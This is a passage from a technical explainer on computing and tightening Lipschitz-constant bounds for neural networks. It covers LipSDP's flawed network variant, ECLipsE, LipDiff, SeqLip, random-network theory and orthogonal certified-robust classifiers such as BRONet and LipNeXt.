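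### An error in the most accurate variant

The method described so far, with one weight per unit, is the "neuron" variant of LipSDP. A "layer" variant uses the same weight for all units in a layer, which is faster and looser. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a "network" variant with an additional weight for every pair of units, and presented it as the most accurate of the three. It relies on the inequality

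(e₁ − e₂)·((d₁ − d₂) − (e₁ − e₂)) ≥ 0

which applies the rule for one unit to the difference between two units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality can fail.

The one-pixel network above shows why. When the pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), the first unit's input falls from 1 to 0 and the second's from −1 to −2. Both inputs change by −1, but the outputs change by −1 and 0 because the second unit stays off. The left side of the inequality is then (−1)·(0 + 1) = −1.

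In this network d₁ = d₂, so the inequality would force e₁ = e₂, and the output could never change. The network variant therefore accepts any positive number as a bound on a constant that is actually 1. Pauli and colleagues' own counterexample has essentially the same weights but uses tanh instead of ReLU. That network closely follows a cosine curve, whose steepest slope is 1, and the variant again accepts arbitrarily small bounds.

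The original proof starts from the fact that, on a single image, the differences between two units in input and output obey the slope rule, because both units lie on the same ReLU curve. This doesn't carry over to a Lipschitz constant, which compares two images, because each unit then moves from its own starting point on the curve. The same change in input can change one unit's output and leave the other's at zero.

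Pauli and colleagues repair the theorem by dropping the pairs, which makes T diagonal and leaves the neuron and layer variants. Some inequalities between pairs of units do hold. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) proves, for example, that

(d₁ − d₂)² + 2e₁e₂ ≥ 0

It also describes every valid quadratic inequality for changes in a layer of ReLUs. Using all of them lowered the bound for one small network from 1.2528 to 1.1817, but the description requires 4ⁿ conditions for n units, or about a trillion for 20 units.

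Splittgerber still used the faulty network variant for most of the ReLU networks in the 2026 experiments with exact constants. For the wine-quality network, it gave 1.30, below the exact constant of 1.74, while the neuron variant gave 1.84, about 6% too high. The network variant also produced the value that was too low for the bike-sharing network, on which the other two variants did not converge. That error could have occurred without a numerical failure, since even a perfect solution of the network variant's program can be too low.

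The neuron variant gives a looser bound on some networks. When Splittgerber tested an extension of it to the sorting activation MaxMin, the bound was 2.87 for a wine network with an exact constant of 2.79, but 8.83 for an abalone network with an exact constant of 4.49.

### ECLipsE

The matrix in LipSDP grows with the total number of units, so the computation quickly becomes too large for deep networks. Most of the matrix's blocks are zero, because each layer connects only to the next. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this to replace the single large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), this method is sound only when its setting for adding pairs of units is zero.

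Xu and Sivaranjani instead work through the network one layer at a time. For each layer they compute a matrix Mᵢ such that

Δzᵢᵀ·Mᵢ·Δzᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖²

where Δzᵢ is the change in the layer's outputs. For an input change of length 1, this confines Δzᵢ to an ellipsoid. The product bound confines it to a ball, which has the same radius in every direction. The ellipsoid also records which directions can change less, so the next layer's bound can take this into account.

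The calculation starts with M₀ = I, and each layer's matrix follows from the one before:

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼·ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

Λᵢ is the diagonal matrix of the layer's weights λ, up to a constant factor. If M is the matrix for the last hidden layer and W is the final weight matrix, the bound is the square root of the spectral norm of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this sequence of small conditions is equivalent to LipSDP's large condition. ECLipsE gives up the joint choice of all the weights and instead chooses each layer's weights with a small semidefinite program that accounts for only the following layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all units in a layer the same weight, 2 divided by the spectral norm of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, and needs no semidefinite program.

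In the two-pixel network, the spectral norm of W₁W₁ᵀ is 10, so ECLipsE-Fast sets both weights to 0.2. M₁ then has the rows (0.15, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.15). It allows a change of length up to √10 when the two units' outputs move by equal amounts in opposite directions, but only √5 when they move together. The product bound allows √10 in every direction. The outgoing weights (3, −2) point mostly in the direction of opposite movement, so the bound falls only slightly, from √130 to √127.5 (about 11.3). ECLipsE gives √125, the same as LipSDP, because with one hidden layer there are no later weight choices to take into account.

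For a network with n hidden layers of m units each, Xu and Sivaranjani derive running times on the order of n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. They tested the methods on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. For networks with 80 units per layer, the table gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound and the time a laptop took to compute it.

| Layers | LipSDP, neuron variant | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
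|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 in 9 s | 0.84 in 1.4 s | 0.92 in 0.004 s |
| 10 | 0.83 in 44 s | 0.83 in 12 s | 0.91 in 0.02 s |
| 20 | 0.76 in 303 s | 0.77 in 28 s | 0.88 in 0.05 s |
| 50 | over 15 minutes | 0.67 in 82 s | 0.82 in 0.09 s |
| 100 | over 15 minutes | 0.56 in 157 s | 0.75 in 0.14 s |

ECLipsE gives bounds almost as tight as LipSDP's and is much faster. But even at 100 layers, its bound is slightly more than half the product bound, a reduction of about 0.6% per layer. The improvement also shrinks as layers get wider. With 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 0.62 times the product bound at 20 units per layer, 0.85 times at 100 and 0.91 times at 1,000. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000 units per layer, whereas ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes at 300.

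These networks are random, and trained ones may behave differently. On MNIST classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 units, Xu and Sivaranjani found that ECLipsE, ECLipsE-Fast and LipSDP gave very similar bounds, and they recommend ECLipsE-Fast for such shallow networks. In the comparison by Kuang and colleagues, ECLipsE improved the bound on a trained MNIST network by about a third.

Like LipSDP, ECLipsE bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, and for both methods, using only one column of the first weight matrix gives a bound for one pixel. ECLipsE-Fast is fast enough to repeat this for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

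### LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem

Standard software for semidefinite programs needs a lot of memory. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, avoid this by turning LipSDP into a problem that can be solved by gradient descent, with the same hardware and software used to train networks. They replace the requirement that the matrix have no positive eigenvalue with a penalty added to the quantity being minimised. The penalty is the largest positive eigenvalue times a fixed number.

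The penalty has to be large enough that violating the requirement cannot lower the minimum. Wang and colleagues calculate such a penalty from the network's weights. For an input change of length at most 1, a first-layer unit's output can change by at most the length of its row of weights, and similar limits hold in later layers. These limits cap the total size of all the changes, and that cap determines the penalty. With this penalty, the problem has the same minimum as LipSDP. Every set of weights tried during the minimization also gives a valid bound, so one can stop at any time.

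The LipDiff program starts from weights that reproduce the product bound exactly. The table shows its results for a single class's logit. The dense network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and the CIFAR-10 network, which classifies small colour photographs, has three convolutional and three dense layers.

| Network | Product bound | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 9.31 | 4.82 in 55 s | 4.90 in 29 s |
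| MNIST, convolutional | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 in 3 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 in 46 minutes |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the dense network's Lipschitz constant of 4.82 means that changing one pixel by one grey level moves this logit by at most 4.82/255, or about 0.019. If the other nine logits have similar bounds, no class probability can change by more than about 0.01.

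LipDiff gives much tighter bounds when the descent starts from the product bound. Starting from random weights, it lowered the bound only to 2,202 on the MNIST convolutional network and 1,732 on the CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012. They had to cut the network into parts and multiply the parts' bounds, which gave a bound 73% below the product bound.

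To save time, LipDiff estimates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which is related to power iteration and also approaches the true value from below. A sound final bound therefore needs the exact eigenvalue or an upper bound on it. Wang and colleagues keep the full matrix in memory to compute the eigenvalue exactly, which is one reason the CIFAR-10 run used 60 gigabytes.

Xu and Sivaranjani had much less success with LipDiff on their deep random networks. With 80 units per layer, its bound was 1.7 times the product bound at 20 layers and 156 times at 30 layers. For one network with 50 layers of 40 units, it was 2.6 million times the product bound. LipDiff starts from the product bound, which should prevent such results, and it isn't clear what went wrong. Both bounds are sound, so one can use the product bound in these cases, since it is smaller.

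### Using the region around one image

All the bounds so far are global. Near a particular image, few units can switch, and a bound that accounts for this can be much smaller. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends ECLipsE to compute such a bound over a region containing all inputs within a chosen Euclidean distance of one image.

This method gives each unit its own limits α and β on the slope. It uses the bounds for earlier layers to find the range of the unit's input within the region. A ReLU's slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so if the input can't change sign, both limits equal that slope. Only a ReLU whose input can change sign keeps the full range from 0 to 1. The tighter limits give a tighter bound for the next layer, and so on through the network.

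The two-pixel network has a tighter bound for inputs within distance 0.1 of the image (0.9, 0.9). At the image, 2x₁ + x₂ is 2.7, and within the region it can change by at most √5 × 0.1, or about 0.22. The first unit's input, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, therefore stays between 0.48 and 0.92, while the second unit's stays negative. Since both slopes are known, the network is linear in this region and the bound on the Euclidean constant is exact, at √45 instead of the global √125. Unlike the global bound, this one depends on the biases, because they help determine which units are on.

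Xu and Sivaranjani report that for very small regions, their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the central image, which is the tightest possible bound. Computing time still grows in proportion to the number of layers. The method measures changes by their Euclidean length, but the user can choose any inputs and outputs, so it can directly bound the effect of one pixel on one logit.

### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

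The one-pixel question concerns the largest entry of the Jacobian, for which a norm of the whole matrix is only a substitute. Several methods bound the individual entries. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) summarises an early one, FastLip (Weng et al., 2018), as sorting the units into those that are always on in the region, those that are always off and those that could be either.

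As in LipBaB, one can then let the slope of each undecided unit range from 0 to 1 and use interval arithmetic to get a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The largest absolute value in the ranges for a class's logit is an upper bound on that logit's ℓ1 constant in the region.

Suppose each pixel of the two-pixel network can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, or about 25 grey levels. Around the image (0.5, 0.5), 2x₁ + x₂ stays between 1.2 and 1.8. Both units stay off, so the bound for each pixel is 0. Around (0.7, 0.5), 2x₁ + x₂ ranges from 1.6 to 2.2, so the first unit could be on or off, and the second is off. The slope for pixel 1 is then between 0 and 6. The bound of 6 is exact because the region contains images where the first unit is on. Over all allowed images, the bound would be 10.

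The same procedure works for smooth activations, which have no activation patterns for an exact search to enumerate. For example, if a swish unit's input stays between 3 and 5, its slope stays between about 1.03 and 1.09.

Interval arithmetic is fast, but it treats related quantities as if they could vary independently. Suppose an undecided unit with slope s feeds two later units that are both on and reach the logit with weights 3 and −2. Their combined effect is 3s − 2s = s, which lies between 0 and 1. Computing a separate range for each later unit gives 0 to 1 for both, and combining those ranges gives −2 to 3. Multiplying the fixed parts of the network together first helps in this case, because the weights combine to 3 − 2 = 1 before s enters the calculation.

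In larger networks, changing the order does not always avoid the problem. A similar problem affects the ranges of the units' inputs. ExLipBaB reduces this second problem by writing each unit's input as a linear formula in the pixels for as long as the units before it are decided. For each undecided unit, it adds a new variable with its own range, so later terms that contain the same variable can cancel.

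RecurJac (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) bounds the Jacobian recursively, layer by layer, and allows any norm. To bound the ℓ∞ constant, Shi and colleagues (2022) replace fixed intervals with linear upper and lower bounds, which they carry backwards through the calculation of the Jacobian. The ℓ1 constant requires bounds on the separate entries instead of their sum.

If the bound is still too loose, one can branch on the undecided units, as LipBaB does, and stop the search early. Shi and colleagues also combine their bounds with branching.

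Jacobian bounds work best on small regions. Over all possible inputs, almost every unit is undecided, and Splittgerber's results show how much this loosens the bounds. The table compares ExLipBaB's bounds before any branching with the product bound and the exact constant, all for Euclidean length.

| Network | Before branching | Product bound | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, ReLU | 4.78 | 5.86 | 1.74 |
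| Abalone, ReLU | 15.22 | 14.27 | 11.21 |
| Bike sharing, ReLU | 20,846 | 30,848 | 10,802 |
| Bike sharing, MaxMin | 58,484 | 13,145 | unknown |

Two of these bounds are worse than the product bound. For ReLU networks, this can't happen in the ℓ1 norm, because the bound on each entry is at most the corresponding entry in the product of the absolute weight matrices. The absolute-weight bound also can't exceed the product bound in the ℓ1 norm, though it can in Euclidean length.

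### Polynomial optimisation

Another approach is to write the derivative as a polynomial in the slopes of the units, such as 6a₁ + 4a₂ for pixel 1 of the two-pixel network. In deeper networks, the polynomial contains products of the slopes along each route. The largest value of this polynomial over the allowed slopes is an upper bound on the derivative.

Maximising a polynomial is hard in general, but standard convex relaxations give an upper bound. Higher levels of relaxation tend to give tighter bounds but take much longer to solve. LipOpt (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) can use smaller relaxations because each unit connects to only part of the network. It covers differentiable activations and bounds the ℓ∞ constant. Bounding the polynomial for each pixel separately would bound the ℓ1 constant instead.

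Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ReLU networks in the same year by describing the slopes with polynomial conditions. For a ReLU with input z and slope a, one can require

a·(1 − a) = 0 and (2a − 1)·z ≥ 0

The equation restricts the slope a to 0 or 1, and the inequality then requires a = 1 when z is positive and a = 0 when z is negative. As in LipMIP, each unit's state therefore depends on the image, but a relaxation may still give a bound above the exact maximum.

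### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the local Lipschitz constant statistically. It computes the gradient at many random points near an image and records the largest gradient norm in each batch of points. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to these values and uses the distribution's estimated upper limit as the Lipschitz constant. The method works with any norm, and for the one-pixel question the norm is the gradient's largest absolute entry.

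This only requires computing gradients, so it works for networks far too large for LipSDP. But as Fazlyab and colleagues point out, the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Suppose the slope is 100 in one billionth of the region and at most 1 everywhere else. Half a million random points have about a 0.05% chance of including one from the steep part. Without such a point, the fitted distribution will almost certainly put the maximum near 1.

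The statistical estimate in Jordan and Dimakis's MNIST experiments was of this kind, and it fell well below the exact values. Another way to find steep points is gradient ascent, which Luo and colleagues use to check the Lipschitz constants of activation functions. It may find a steeper slope than random sampling does, but it also gives only a lower bound on the true constant. These lower bounds are still useful for judging how much an upper bound could be tightened. If a sampled slope is 4 and a sound upper bound is 5, the true constant lies between them, so a tighter method could lower the upper bound by at most a fifth.

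## How loose the bounds are on image classifiers

On the small networks for which Splittgerber and Jordan and Dimakis found exact values, the product bound is within roughly a factor of ten of the true constant. For larger classifiers, the true constant is known only to lie between the largest gradient found and an upper bound computed from the weights. On some modern networks, these two values differ by a factor with about 40 digits.

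### The loss at each activation layer

Much of the looseness arises because the directions of greatest stretch in neighbouring layers rarely line up. Scaman and Virmaux's second algorithm, SeqLip, calculates how closely the ReLUs can align these directions.

SeqLip writes every weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. It then cuts the Jacobian into pieces, each containing one activation layer. For a layer in the middle of the network, the piece is

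√Σₖ₊₁ · Vₖ₊₁ᵀ · Dₖ · Uₖ · √Σₖ

where Dₖ records which units are on. Each middle layer thus gives the square root of its singular values to the piece on either side, while the first and last layers keep theirs whole. For each piece, SeqLip looks for the on/off pattern with the largest spectral norm, and it multiplies these norms. The result is a sound bound that never exceeds the product bound, provided that every maximum is exact.

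For layers of up to about 20 units, one can try all patterns. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which may stop short of the maximum, and for the largest they keep only the top 200 singular values. Both shortcuts can only make the result too low, so this version, Greedy SeqLip, is an approximation, not a guaranteed bound.

How much can SeqLip gain? Suppose that each layer has one singular value far above the rest. Let u be the direction in which the layer sends its most-stretched input, and v the direction that the next layer stretches most, both of length 1. The ReLUs between them then reduce the product by the factor

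max |a₁u₁v₁ + a₂u₂v₂ + … + aₙuₙvₙ|

over all choices of aᵢ = 0 or 1. The best choice turns on either all units where uᵢvᵢ is positive or all units where it is negative. If u and v are independent random directions and the layer is wide, the absolute values |uᵢvᵢ| add up to about 2/π, and each sign accounts for half of that. So the factor is about 1/π, or 0.32. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, and the product bound is then too large by at least π⁴, or roughly 100.

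The gain guaranteed by Scaman and Virmaux's theorem shrinks quickly as a layer's second singular value grows relative to its first. The gain per activation layer is 3.1 when the second singular value is negligible, but about 1.9 when it is a tenth of the first. At four tenths, the theorem guarantees almost no gain. The theorem also assumes that layers point in independent directions, which may not be true of trained layers because training adjusts them together.

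The table gives Scaman and Virmaux's results for three kinds of trained network. The small networks have two inputs and 20 units per layer, so searching a fine grid of inputs gives nearly the exact constant. For the MNIST networks, the last column comes from simulated annealing, a random search that gradually concentrates on the steepest places found. All values use Euclidean length.

| Network | Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
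|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| Two inputs | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 36.2 million | 5.45 million | – |

SeqLip tightens the bound far less than the random-direction estimate predicts. AlexNet has seven activation layers between its eight linear ones, so the estimate predicts an improvement by a factor of π⁷, or about 3,000, but the bound fell by a factor of only 6.6. For the ten-layer networks, the predicted factor is π⁹, or about 30,000, but the bounds fell by factors of 7.8 and 5.4.

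The product bound can still be far from the true constant. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, where that constant is known, the bound is about 1,100 times too large, and SeqLip removes only a small part of the excess. SeqLip still multiplies one norm per activation layer, and it allows activation patterns that no input produces. For AlexNet, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the product bound would allow a change of one level in one colour value to shift a logit by 142,000. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether AlexNet's true constant is anywhere near the bound.

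### Forty orders of magnitude

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured both bounds on ResNet50, a 50-layer network. They trained it on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian across 200,000 of these images, and their upper bound is the product bound. The two bounds differed by as much as about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the product bound was around 10²⁷.

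A factor of 10⁴⁰ over 50 layers means the bound loosens by an average factor of about 6.3 per layer. For the ten-layer MNIST network in the table, the factor is about 2.9 per layer if the slope found there is close to the maximum.

Khromov and Singh argue that the true Lipschitz constant is close to the lower bound, at least for images that resemble the data. In one test, they blended the 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the largest Jacobians for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, into a million new images. The Jacobians at the blends were larger than at ordinary pictures, but less than twice as large. In their smaller experiments, adversarial examples and images unlike the training data also raised the lower bound only slightly.

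They also trained a classifier with two inputs, so they could sample the whole input square densely. The largest gradient at a training point was 135.8, the largest among a million points was 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes. Training points tend to lie close to them, which would explain why the largest gradient at a training point was so close to the maximum.

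This is good evidence about a region around the data, but weaker evidence about the global constant, which also covers images of static. On Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network, the largest gradient at an image from the dataset was 38, but simulated annealing found one of 108. Sampling also fell well short of the maximum in Jordan and Dimakis's experiments. Nobody has shown that ResNet50's global constant is within even a factor of a thousand of the measured lower bound, although a factor of 10⁴⁰ would be very surprising.

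The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. For all of ImageNet, it would require 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that this takes almost as much computation as training the network.

Depth alone doesn't determine the gap. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the product bound with estimates of the local constant near given images for ResNet-110, which has more than twice as many layers as ResNet50 but much narrower ones. The comparison covers an ordinary network and three others trained on images with added random noise.

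| Noise level in training | Local estimate | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.12 | 27 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 0.25 | 25 | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| 0.50 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |

Without noise, the two figures differ by a factor of 100 million, which is far smaller than ResNet50's 10⁴⁰. The two studies may differ partly because of how they handle batch normalisation, since bounding it separately from the convolutions can inflate the product.

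Training with the lowest noise level made the network almost nine times less sensitive by the local estimate, but raised its product bound by a factor of 44. Ranking the networks by product bound would put the ordinary one ahead of two that appear far more stable. The local estimates could be too low, but that seems unlikely to reverse the order.

### Networks with random weights

The Lipschitz constant of a trained network is known only to lie within a wide interval, but mathematicians have almost completely determined it for networks with random weights. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of N units. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 2/N, except in the last layer, where the variance is 1. This is a variant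 of He initialisation, a common way to choose a network's weights before training.

For very wide networks without biases, they prove that the Euclidean constant is, with high probability,

about √(d·(1 + ln L))

where "about" allows for a fixed factor that doesn't depend on the network. Depth hardly matters. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the formula by less than 2.4.

The product bound behaves quite differently. A large square matrix of this kind has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.83. The first matrix has a norm of about √2 when N is much larger than d, and the last has a norm of about √N. The product bound is therefore about

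√2 · 2.83^(L−1) · √N

With ten hidden layers, the product bound is roughly 16,000·√N, while the formula for the true constant gives 51 for MNIST's 784 inputs. The true constant is much smaller because about half the units are off on any given image, and the weights are scaled so that each layer preserves length on average. The product bound includes a factor of 2.83 for each of those layers. It also grows with width, although the true constant doesn't.

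An earlier paper by the same group, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), had an upper bound that grew exponentially with depth, which left open whether the Lipschitz constant itself grows that fast. The new result shows that it does not, at least for wide networks without biases. With biases from a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian, the lower bound stays the same and the upper bound becomes about √d·(√L + √(ln N)), which is still far from exponential. But the bias-free theorem needs N to be at least of the order d·L⁶·(1 + ln L), which would mean billions of units per layer for MNIST and ten hidden layers.

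The ℓ1 constant, which matters for the one-pixel question, is of the same order as the Euclidean one, √(d·(1 + ln L)). With 784 pixels, the theorem therefore implies that at some inputs a single pixel has a slope of the order of 28 or more. At any fixed image, the gradient of such a network behaves like a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, so its length is about 28 but the largest single-pixel slope is usually only between 3 and 4.

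So in these networks, the gradient at a random image estimates the Euclidean constant fairly well but the ℓ1 constant poorly. In their proof, Dirksen and colleagues got a nearly optimal lower bound from the gradient at one point for Euclidean length but not for ℓ1, where they had to compare many pairs of inputs that differ along one fixed direction. Their inputs can be any real numbers, including negative ones, and trained weights are not random, so the result doesn't carry over directly to real classifiers. It is still a reason to be careful about using sampled gradients to estimate the effect of one pixel.

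### What training and width do to the two bounds

Training raises both bounds. Khromov and Singh measured both in fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a collection of short signals modelled on handwritten digits. With 256 units per hidden layer, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. By these figures, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower hardly changed in the narrow network and fell by a factor of four in the wide one, although Khromov and Singh describe the bounds as drifting apart.

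AlexNet also becomes more sensitive with training. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2026) compared the network's outputs on pairs of ImageNet pictures and found that, for pictures equally far apart, the outputs differed much more after training than before. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a classifier has to separate pictures for which an untrained network gives almost the same output.

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Both bounds and the error on new images rose until the network was just large enough to fit all its training images, then fell as the width increased further. A network barely large enough to fit them seems to need sharper changes in its output than a larger network does. Mislabelled images force more of these changes, and they raised the lower bound as long as the network could still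 fit them.

*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) agrees only in part. For residual and fully connected networks, models that withstood attacks better also had smaller lower bounds, but the product bound did not fall meaningfully as the models grew. Together with the noise experiment on ResNet-110, this suggests that the product bound is a poor measure of an ordinary network's sensitivity, even for comparing networks.

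### Building networks whose bound is tight

The alternative is to choose a network for which the product bound cannot be very loose. A square matrix is orthogonal if it preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. Orthogonal layers stretch no direction more than another, so the bound does not become loose through a mismatch between the directions that consecutive layers stretch most.

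A ReLU layer discards any part of a change that reaches inactive units, but MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, preserves the whole change. As long as the order within each pair stays the same, MaxMin applies a fixed permutation, which is also an orthogonal matrix. GroupSort does the same with larger groups. The Jacobian of a network of square orthogonal layers and MaxMin is therefore a product of orthogonal matrices. It preserves length at every image where the network is differentiable, so the product bound of 1 is exact both locally and globally.

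The bound is exact for changes measured by Euclidean length, but it may still be up to 28 times too large for a change to one pixel of an MNIST image.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, groups methods for keeping layers orthogonal, or at least keeping their norms at or below 1, by where they impose the constraint. The oldest method adds a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero when W is orthogonal. Training balances this penalty against classification accuracy, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal and one must still bound their norms afterwards.

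One can also compute the weights from free parameters by a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is any matrix with linearly independent columns. This W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, which cannot change the vector's length. If V is the single column (1, 1), for instance, W has the rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). It swaps two numbers and flips their signs. For convolutions, they apply the formula to the small matrix at each frequency. Some earlier formulas require a series or an iteration that the computer has to cut off, and the resulting layers can slightly exceed a norm of 1.

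The newest method changes the training algorithm. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal matrices and multiply each one by a very nearly orthogonal matrix at every training step. Small errors build up, so after each pass through the training data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Penalising the estimated norms of the layers works almost as well as making the layers orthogonal. Lai and colleagues put different layers into the same architecture and trained it on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images. The penalised version classified 86.7% of test images correctly and their orthogonal version 87.2%. The shares with a guarantee against small changes were 78.1% and 78.3%. But the penalised version relies on power iteration, which can underestimate the norms, so a sound guarantee needs a final check with a method that approaches the norm from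 above.

### Why ReLU cannot compute |x| under these limits

Huster and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a ReLU network cannot compute the absolute value |x| if every layer's Lipschitz constant is kept at 1, even though |x| itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues credit a related result to Anil, Lucas and Grosse, who introduced GroupSort in 2019.

With one hidden layer, the network computes a sum of terms wᵢ·ReLU(aᵢx + bᵢ), plus a constant. To compute |x|, it needs a slope of 1 when x is very large and −1 when x is very negative. Only units with positive aᵢ contribute to the slope when x is very large, so their products wᵢaᵢ must add up to 1. Only units with negative aᵢ contribute when x is very negative, so their products must add up to −1. The absolute values of all the products therefore add up to at least 2. But that sum is at most the norm of a times the norm of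 w, which cannot exceed 1 if each layer has a norm of at most 1. The steepest multiple of |x| the network can compute is therefore |x|/2.

More layers don't help the network compute |x|. The slope of |x| has size 1 on both sides of zero, so no layer can shrink the effect of a change in x, because later layers couldn't restore it. Every unit whose input varies with x must therefore be on for all x, but that would make the network linear, and |x| is not linear.

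A network with MaxMin can compute |x| using two layers that each have a norm of exactly 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts it into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained norms can approximate any function with the corresponding Lipschitz constant, but their proof is for changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues note that it doesn't immediately extend to the Euclidean norm.

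ReLU can be rescued by a skip connection, provided that one bounds the whole block at once. The simplest example is

x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|

The usual rule for skip connections bounds this block's Lipschitz constant by 1 + 2 = 3, but its slope is always 1 or −1, so the actual constant is 1. A family of layers extends the example to many features and keeps the constant at 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and others proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with a constant of 1 on a bounded region. Whether this holds for several outputs is an open question. The problem therefore comes from bounding ReLU layers one by one, not from ReLU itself.

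EfficientNets fit this approach badly because Swish doesn't preserve lengths and depthwise convolutions rarely do. Hu and colleagues prove that a depthwise convolution with stride 1 and wrap-around edges preserves the length of every change only if each kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift a channel and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions and instead shifts some of the channels by one position. One can still train an EfficientNet with small norms, but its product bound will not be exact in the same way.

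### Accuracy and cost

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a large enough margin to guarantee that no change within a stated distance alters the answer. The most common distance is 36/255 in Euclidean length, which includes any change of up to 36 levels in one colour value of one pixel.

The table compares BRONet, the network by Lai and colleagues, with LipNeXt, which overtook it in January 2026. "Generated" means the training data included images made by a diffusion model.

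| Data | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
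| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, generated | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

The best unconstrained classifiers reach over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on ImageNet. A tight bound therefore lowers accuracy modestly for ten classes of small pictures and a great deal for 1,000 classes of photographs. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network to get guarantees at a distance of 1, which is enough to change one colour value from 0 to 255. It classified 41.0% of images correctly and certified 22.4%.

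One can trade ordinary accuracy for larger guarantees. A 2022 network called AOL, trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, certified 49.0% of images at 108/255, more than either network in the table, but classified only 71.6% correctly.

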